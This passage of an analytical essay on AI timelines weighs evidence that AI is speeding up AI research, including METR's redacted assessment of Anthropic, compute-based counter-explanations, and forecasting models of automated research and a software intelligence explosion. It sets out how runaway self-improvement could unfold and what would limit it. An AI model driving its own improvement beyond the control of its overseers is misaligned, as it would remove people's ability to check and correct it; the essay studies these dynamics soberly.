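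A new method would have to learn, as people do, from outcomes that are few and slow to arrive. Or developers might build AI graders reliable enough to replace the missing scores, though the tests of judgment described above give little reason to think current models could do this.

Naam's data seem to support this reading, because Faisal reports that the gap between forecasts and real work has roughly tripled since June. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's horizon would only a little more than double between June and October, so the gap between METR's trend and real work could not have tripled even if real-work horizons had not grown at all. The forecasts Naam used must have risen faster than METR's measured trend, so the tripling exaggerates how fast real work is falling behind. Some widening is still plausible, and would mean that a fixed delay is not enough.

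### What the two readings imply for 2027 to 2033

Faisal reports that Naam's adjusted estimate of OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work is 16 minutes. The table starts from that figure in October 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach a work week (40 hours) and a work month (167 hours). The first row assumes that real work follows METR's recent trend after a delay. The other two rows apply Redwood Research's estimate that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

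| Growth of real-work horizon | Doubling time | Work week at 80% | Work month at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as METR's trend | 3.6 months | December 2028 | July 2029 |
| Half as fast | 7.2 months | February 2031 | May 2032 |
| A third as fast | 10.8 months | April 2033 | February 2035 |

A compute slowdown between 2028 and 2031 would affect the lower rows more, so their dates could easily be later. All the dates are for the kinds of research work OpenAI measured. Occupations that rely on vision or physical skill would probably take longer.

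If judgment needs a method that nobody has invented, extending a trend will not give a date. A forecaster has to guess the chance of a breakthrough instead. For example, a 10% chance each year from the start of 2027 gives a 52% chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2033. The median date would fall inside the period, but there would still be a large chance of a much longer wait.

The choice of reading matters less for an Automated Coder than for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because much of coding is easy to check, whereas the choice of experiments is not. In early 2026, Redwood Research thought AI was at least several years from matching top human experts at choosing experiments, if that skill kept improving at its current rate. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 therefore requires either this skill to improve unusually fast or AI to speed up its own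 improvement.

The second route could also lead to a new training method sooner. An AI that writes and tests software very quickly could help researchers try many more ideas, even if people still had to choose most of them. Redwood Research's author notes that much current progress comes from fairly unexciting work, and that fast engineers with mediocre taste would still speed up progress considerably. Partly for this reason, the author raised the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Someone who believes judgment needs a new training method can therefore still expect human-level AI before 2033. Whether it arrives by then depends on how much research AI can do without good judgment, and on whether expensive experiments become the bottleneck.

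### Results that would tell them apart

The most direct test of whether the delay stays constant is to give successive models the same judgment tasks. If models first match people on a checkable task in 2026 and on a comparable judgment task in 2028, the delay is two years. Repeating this with harder tasks of both kinds would show whether the delay is growing. TASTE is currently too small for such comparisons. Reliably detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 350 pairs per model if each model judged a different set, and fewer if they all judged the same set.

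Epoch AI's tests could provide evidence sooner. If judgment follows the same curve as other skills, models should soon start to meet the full standard on open-ended tasks such as planning a research project. If they keep mastering coding and chart-making but their research plans don't improve, scarce feedback becomes the more likely explanation. The rubric scores matter as well as the number of tasks passed, because scores can rise steadily without affecting the pass rate until they are close to 100%.

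Researchers could also test whether skills transfer between fields by training a model heavily on mathematics and programming while keeping the amount of pretraining the same. If the model then made better choices in an unrelated field, such as planning biology experiments, that would suggest that judgment grows along with checkable skills. No improvement would suggest that each field needs its own feedback. Developers are best placed to run this experiment, since outsiders rarely know what went into a model's training.

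METR could extend its uplift pilot by having one group make a script run faster and another choose and carry out a small research project. Experts would grade the projects without knowing which model each participant had used. If newer models helped both groups by similar factors, forecasters would have better grounds for using coding uplift to estimate uplift on research as a whole.

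## Evidence from inside AI companies

Trends in compute, time horizons and benchmark scores mostly show how fast AI improved while people did nearly all the research. If AI now speeds up that research, and does so more each year, extrapolating those trends will underestimate future progress. The evidence for this speedup comes mainly from inside AI companies, and it could change forecast dates more than another year of benchmark scores would.

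Suppose a milestone is six years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles and stays there, the milestone arrives in three years. If the pace doubles in the first year and then rises by half every year, it arrives in a little over two. However, applying such a speedup to METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months risks counting the same speedup twice, because that figure already reflects whatever help AI gave the developers of the models METR measured. A forecast based on it would be too slow only if that help keeps growing.

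### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

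Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team was not unanimous. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

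The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may arise because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later increase. The newest models score so high on many of the benchmarks that their exact position is hard to measure.

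Unreleased models strongly affect the result. METR placed them on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. The public ECI shows no doubling either, since its top score rose about as fast in the year after GPT-5 as the earlier trend implied. The figure of 1.9 therefore depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. METR did not test them itself and worked only from Anthropic's records and interviews.

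METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

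AI mostly helped people do research instead of replacing them. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

#### The missing evidence

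Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It redacted key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

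Forecasters most need estimates of algorithmic progress and an account of the bottlenecks. The estimates would show whether Anthropic had found better methods or had trained its models on more tasks like those in the benchmarks. The account of bottlenecks would help show how long the faster pace could last. METR found nothing likely to stop the acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot examine its reasons.

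METR's judgement deserves some weight because it was free to state its overall conclusions and had seen much more than any other outsider. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

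### From faster researchers to faster progress

When AI makes researchers faster, AI progress speeds up by less than the researchers do, because they still have to wait for experiments. Suppose a researcher spends four days preparing an experiment and six days waiting for the result. If AI makes the preparation four times as fast, the cycle falls from ten days to seven, so research goes only about 1.4 times as fast. She could run several experiments at once, but only if the company gives her enough compute.

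Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, allows for some of this flexibility. If researchers become four times as fast and experimental compute stays on its previous trend, algorithms improve 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. But effective compute also depends on training compute, which AI assistance does not directly increase. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, algorithms account for 56% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Overall progress is then 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 2.1, or about 1.6 times as fast.

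The same calculation can start from the overall pace and give the speedup that researchers would need. The last column of the table assumes that the company also raises experimental compute above its trend by the same factor.

| Overall pace | Researcher speedup, with compute on trend | Researcher speedup, with compute raised equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
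| 2 times | 6.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 times | 16 times | 4.5 times |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes a similar calculation and finds that doubling the pace requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra then raises this to about ten times, because Anthropic had already been going faster for months and faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Keeping the pace at double therefore requires more and more help from AI.

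A tenfold speedup helps much more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams have to coordinate and some steps must follow others. Cotra compares the speedup to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. One of the main disputes about METR's assessment is whether Anthropic's staff were working at anything like that speed.

### Experimental compute as a rival explanation

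Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute, and he thinks it would be strange if Anthropic had not done so. He calculates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave researchers no help.

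In a later article, Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic increased experimental compute by the same factor as AI increased researchers' productivity. Under that assumption, the exponents in Greenblatt's formula imply that AI deserves 55% of the credit and compute 45%. AI would then account for 44 of the 80 percentage points that METR attributes to it, and compute for the other 36.

One reply is that Anthropic may have been unable to get that much extra compute cheaply. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the article, reports that Tadepalli accepts this as a weakness. But he calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. The company might also have been slow to move compute from other uses, which Tadepalli considers unlikely.

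OpenAI's experience suggests that companies can move compute quickly. In August, after new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, the compute assigned to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. However, OpenAI already had this compute, so the episode does not show how easily a company can get more.

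Spending figures do not show whether Tadepalli's explanation is right. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew threefold a year. Anthropic clearly had much more compute for experiments than before, but its total compute spending was already growing at a steady fourfold a year, and Tadepalli's explanation requires compute for experiments to have grown faster than its own trend. The public figures do not separate experiments from training or serving customers.

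METR may also have credited AI with the additional experiments because they were worth running only once AI had made them easy to set up. That would reasonably explain the past, but a forecaster still needs to separate the effect of AI's help from the effect of added compute. Suppose AI makes researchers 2.8 times as fast and Anthropic raises experimental compute by the same factor, so that the pace of progress doubles. If experimental compute then falls back to its old trend, the pace drops to 1.4 times the original, even though AI helps researchers as much as before. Compute growth seems likely to slow between about 2028 and 2031, which would weaken any acceleration that depends on it.

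Tadepalli makes a good case that AI's share is below 80%. His figure of 44% is much less certain, because it depends on how Anthropic divided its compute.

### What staff say about their own speedup

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to report how much the latest internal model sped up their own work. The average reported speedup reached about 12 times in October 2026. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but the average is close to the tenfold speedup that Cotra had calculated separately.

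People's estimates of their own productivity can be badly wrong, as they were in METR's first randomised trial. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Speedups on particular tasks can also overstate the gain in the value of the work. A researcher might use AI to make an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken two days by hand, but without AI she would not have thought the chart worth two days. Counting lines of code has a similar problem. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that a large rise in code output implies a much smaller gain in research, though others at METR disagree. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the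 number of projects. If code output more than doubled, researchers would be writing more code for each project.

Tadepalli tests the self-reports by asking what people would give up to keep AI. In Greenblatt's formula, making researchers seven times as fast speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.9. Cutting experimental compute by 91% would slow it by about the same factor, so Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of that compute to losing its best AI models. After allowing for the inefficiency of large teams, Tadepalli finds that Anthropic should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing those models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either conclusion.

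OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. Both answers correspond to working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be somewhat larger.

The survey measures speedup relative to GPT-5.2. If that model already made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, the total speedup would be about twofold. Still, GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, soon after Anthropic's acceleration began, so the survey is quite well suited to measuring what has changed since then.

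A median can also hide large gains by a minority. OpenAI's figures for August show that the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. If the heaviest users gain most and lead the most important projects, the company's overall gain could be far larger than the median employee's. Questions about giving up colleagues or compute are unfamiliar too, and people may answer them no more accurately than questions about speed.

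The OpenAI survey makes it hard to believe that all research work sped up sevenfold or twelvefold. It does not rule out a large acceleration at Anthropic, because the two companies may use AI differently and the table shows that a 2.8-fold speedup would be enough if experimental compute had also risen.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

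By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human working day. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, so an agent that spent eight hours on a failed approach added a full day to the total. Fortune (2026) nevertheless described the August figure as more than three days of research output for each human day.

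Other figures from the same report suggest that AI helps most with the routine parts of research. Fewer researchers now ask colleagues for technical support, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot, so Tadepalli's explanation is plausible there too. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

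Use kept growing, and Udinmwen reports that by November some researchers were running up bills of $23,000 a day. But METR found that OpenAI's capability scores had accelerated much less than its pretraining loss, which suggests that speeding up one part of AI development does not speed up the whole by the same amount.

Less is public about Google DeepMind. Tadepalli thinks the research automation results in its safety report on Gemini 4 look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He also sees the company's recent success as evidence against a large uplift. Six months earlier, its best public model was far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon then did very well on benchmarks. If better internal AI were the main source of progress, the companies that had it should have pulled further ahead.

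This objection matters because the expected lead should be large enough to see if both companies release their best models. If a rival improved at the public trend of 14 ECI points a year, a company progressing twice as fast would gain about seven points on it in six months, nearly as much as separates GPT-5.2 Pro from Claude Fable 5.

Tadepalli accepts that Google DeepMind could still be behind internally, and Anthropic's most recent gains include models it has not released. Google DeepMind may also have had substantial help from its own AI, or compensated with more compute or better ideas. Its recovery therefore weakens the idea that the company with the best internal models will inevitably extend its lead, but it is little evidence of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

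### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI doing research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

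In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its progress. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2 times, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

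At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The announcement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. The threshold allows Anthropic to rely on a forecast, so the company may have met it without measuring a doubling caused by AI. The announcement also isn't independent of METR's assessment, since both draw on the same internal data. But it shows that Anthropic expects AI to contribute more to research in the future, and the company has seen the evidence it removed from METR's report.

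Regular disclosure would make such claims easier to check. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies allocate compute. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. If the compute figures separated experiments from training runs and customer use, and began before October 2025, outsiders could test Tadepalli's explanation directly.

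## Models that turn the evidence into dates

To forecast when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and assumptions about how capable AI must become, how its help with research will grow along the way, and how much compute shortages will slow progress. Simulation models combine such assumptions and calculate the date they imply. The most detailed is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and has revised several times since.

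### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates a leading AI company whose compute and human staff grow along paths set in advance. Researchers use compute to run experiments, which yield better algorithms, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes the company's AI more capable. More capable AI does more of the research, so algorithms improve faster.

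The AI Futures Project divides this process into three stages, the first of which is AI taking over coding. The original version of the model extended METR's time-horizon trend but made the horizon depend on effective compute instead of calendar time. The forecaster chooses the horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that horizon requires. A slowdown in data-centre construction therefore delays the AC, while help from AI brings it forward. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added versions that use coding uplift or revenue instead of the time horizon.

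Before the AC arrives, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. Its default ceiling is 105%, so it crosses 100% at a specific level of ability. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, AI would approach doing all the coding but never reach it.

The second stage runs from the AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Lifland's estimate that a company's best researcher gets four times as much value from each experiment as its median researcher. Lifland also estimated that each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI's taste by 2.3 standard deviations, while Kokotajlo estimated 3. One standard deviation is the typical spread in taste among human researchers.

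In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. Research speed grows faster than exponentially only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Better research taste makes experiments more valuable, but good ideas also become harder to find. In the December version's median case, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighed the gains from better taste. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings got shorter.

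Forecasters give a range for each uncertain number. The model draws a value from each range, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of dates. The AI Futures Project says only some of the numbers are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

| Quantity | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizons of past models | METR's measurements |
| Present capability and its growth (ECI of 161, rising 15 points a year, in August) | Benchmark scores |
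| Present coding uplift | A judgement that weighs conflicting studies and surveys |
| Future compute and staff | Projections |
| Horizon, uplift trend or revenue used to place the AC | Partly data, partly judgement |
| Whether longer horizons get easier to reach | Mostly judgement |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Progress on other tasks, plus one early taste evaluation |
| How ability at AI research carries over to other work | A very rough guess |

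### The two assumptions that move the date most

In the time-horizon version, the date depends heavily on how long a horizon an AC needs and whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. The simplified calculation below shows how these assumptions interact. It starts with an 80% horizon of two hours at the start of February 2026, assumes the first doubling takes four months, and leaves out the compute slowdown and AI's help with research.

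| Time for each doubling | AC needs one month | AC needs one year | AC needs 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | September 2027 | April 2028 | November 2028 |
| Always four months | March 2028 | May 2029 | August 2031 |
| 10% more than the last | November 2028 | May 2031 | December 2038 |

Raising the requirement from a month to a century of work delays the AC by little more than a year if doublings get easier, but by ten years if they get harder. A forecaster who is sure that doublings get easier therefore does not need to specify the requirement precisely.

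The full model is similarly sensitive. In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with a plain exponential, and the AC date moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, brought it back to 2030. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the number controlling the curve's shape could alone move the AC date from 2028 to 2049.

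Uplift is less sensitive to this problem because forecasters disagree less about how much uplift corresponds to an AC, and because its growth should stay close to exponential until the AC is near. But researchers have measured uplift far less precisely than time horizons.

### From AI 2027 to August 2026

*AI 2027* follows one plausible course of AI development all the way through. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors wrote it because they knew of no good scenarios that did this. They set it near the year they considered most likely, which was earlier than their medians.

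The scenario came with a timelines model for a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat stronger than the AC. With its median settings, the model gave January 2027 if horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. Lifland did not fully trust the model, and his own median was 2030, compared with the model's December 2028.

In December 2025 the new model, with Lifland's median settings, forecast that the superhuman coder would arrive in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the old model did. About two years of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added a year, and including experimental compute as an input added another. Other changes to the settings, mostly to the time-horizon trend, added the last year.

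Most of this came from correcting the model. The old version assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even as the easy ideas ran out. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime.

By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had moved the forecasts earlier again. METR's new task suite showed the horizon growing faster, and new models had kept up with the faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he reduced the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. If the doubling time stays at four months, that reduction alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

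| Forecast made | Target | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

Kokotajlo was much more confident in his August median than Lifland was in his. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, whereas Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland had adjusted for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data, which the model does not treat separately.

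Kokotajlo found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But he chose the settings for all three methods and already had a view about the date, which could have influenced him without his noticing, as the August update acknowledges. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Kokotajlo also compared the pace of progress with that in *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was around 75%, which would put the AC in mid-2027.

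The August update also changed what the dates meant. All the forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Previously, some authors had not clearly allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, although the supplementary notes implied that they had.

### Extending revenue

In its simplest form, a revenue forecast needs no measure of AI's abilities. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Reaching $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, requires 5,000-fold growth:

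years = ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 8.52 / 1.41 ≈ 6.0

That gives a date around the end of 2031. The estimate assumes that AI could earn most of the world's income only if it could do most of the world's work.

The project gives this method limited weight. Every earlier technology sector that grew so fast eventually levelled off, although AI might be an exception because it could in principle do any job. Revenue trends also change often. Revenue would reach $100 trillion in autumn 2033 if it tripled each year, but not until 2038 if it only doubled. It is also unknown how much revenue corresponds to AGI. A threshold of $10 trillion would move the original date to spring 2030.

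Revenue has since grown faster than this trend. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue was on course to pass $200 billion a year by December 2026. If it grew 4.1-fold a year from that level, it would reach $100 trillion in spring 2031, only about seven months earlier than originally calculated.

The August version of the AI Futures Model makes revenue depend on capability instead of time. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so when capability grows more slowly in the model, so does revenue. The model still leaves out other reasons revenue might rise, such as higher profit margins or a company using more of its compute to serve customers. The authors expected growth to slow, so they assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, even though Anthropic's had been growing tenfold.

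### Why METR's estimate surprised the model

METR's estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration led to the November forecast. Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the forecast, they adjusted their model to follow the *AI 2027* scenario and found that the adjusted model would reach this speedup only around April 2027. On that measure, Anthropic was about five months ahead of the scenario.

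Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Kokotajlo's August estimates imply a coding uplift of just under 2.5 by early November. Under Greenblatt's formula, speeding up overall progress 1.7 times would require researchers to work about 4.4 times as fast in all parts of their work, not just coding. AI helped that much in very few of the August simulations.

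Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion. METR's 80% could also be too high. If AI accounts for only 44% of the acceleration, as Tadepalli calculates, it contributes a speedup of about 1.4 times, and researchers need to be only 2.7 times as fast. That is much closer to the August forecast.

To produce a new date, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that reached a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026. In these, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. They compared it with several simpler methods:

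| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

A rough calculation shows where the earliest date comes from. In the median filtered simulation, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations better and AI's taste improves by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. At 1.9 times that pace, AI matches the best researcher in a little over six months, or by March 2027. If AI was instead two standard deviations below the median researcher in September, the date moves to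 July 2027.

Filtering can mislead if the model got the speedup wrong because it leaves out the real cause. Suppose a shop's sales model shows sales doubling by Christmas only in simulations where a product becomes fashionable. If sales double because a rival shop has closed for repairs, the remaining simulations will still predict that the fashion continues. Similarly, AI causes Anthropic's acceleration in all the filtered simulations, and nearly all of them project more of it. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speedup in May 2026 to be 1.2, the SAR dates became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months was slower than in most of the simulations they had kept.

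The methods also share much of their evidence, since most use Anthropic's scores, METR's estimates or reports by Anthropic's staff. 凤凰网 points out that a published curve supports the 1.9-fold rise in Anthropic's scores, while outsiders have much less evidence for the 80% share and the 1.7-fold speedup.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one arrived by the end of 2028. He also argues that forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace.

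### METR's simpler model

Kwa built a smaller model to see whether the AI Futures Model's conclusions depended on its complexity. It has eight parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. Its two equations are:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so labour is twice as effective when AI does half of them and ten times as effective when AI does 90%. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows.

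Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, that algorithms were improving fivefold a year, and that compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. The date is most sensitive to β and v, for which there is little direct evidence.

If the growth rates stay constant, together they raise effective compute 13-fold a year. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes e^(4.6/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa's range for 1/v was 1.5 to 4.2, so this would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Starting from 50% in January 2026, AI would reach 99% between September 2028 and mid-2033.

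Kwa makes several deliberately conservative assumptions, namely that AI never does 100% of the research, that superhuman research taste adds no separate gain, and that extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for tasks that people still do. METR published the model in February, before its study of Anthropic, so the 2032 median does not include that evidence.

Kwa expects any reasonable model to put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or developers deliberately slow down. This supports a date within about ten years, but it doesn't independently confirm the AI Futures Model, because Kwa based the simpler model on it. Both models assume that enough effective compute will eventually automate nearly every research task. If choosing good experiments requires feedback that developers cannot yet collect, the share of tasks automated could stop rising well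 below 99%.

### Davidson's toy model and the feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025) ask in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress once it does all the research. Their answer depends on the returns to software research, r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose the company's chips are fixed and each doubling of efficiency lets its AIs do twice as much research. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, ten doublings take 13 months when r is 2, 40 months when r is 1, and about eight years when r is 0.8. The disagreement over whether AI will improve explosively is largely about whether r is above or below 1.

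A toy model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues include in their comparison, gives superintelligence in about a year and therefore an SAR sometime in 2027. But this result assumes that AI's feedback on its own software is strong enough to cause runaway progress, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. Cotra extrapolates the acceleration METR found and reaches a similar conclusion, that superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds.

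Davidson (2026) is less confident than the AI Futures Project. *Updates from METR report* divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings suggest that the first link is much stronger than Davidson had thought. They also make it unlikely that extra labour is almost useless unless training compute grows faster. But they do not test the more moderate possibility that compute will limit progress to a few times today's speed. Davidson remains unsure whether a runaway acceleration will happen.

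Some algorithms also show benefits only in very large training runs, so an AI with a fixed supply of chips might never discover them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects this to be only a small obstacle, given how AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

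Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. In a smooth equation, doublings can become arbitrarily short, but a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from most improvements. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten this cycle. If training a model takes at least two months, for example, a forecast of three new generations in one month cannot be right. The AI Futures Project began simulating training runs in August, which made very fast progress after the AC less likely in its forecasts.

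### Curve shapes and free parameters

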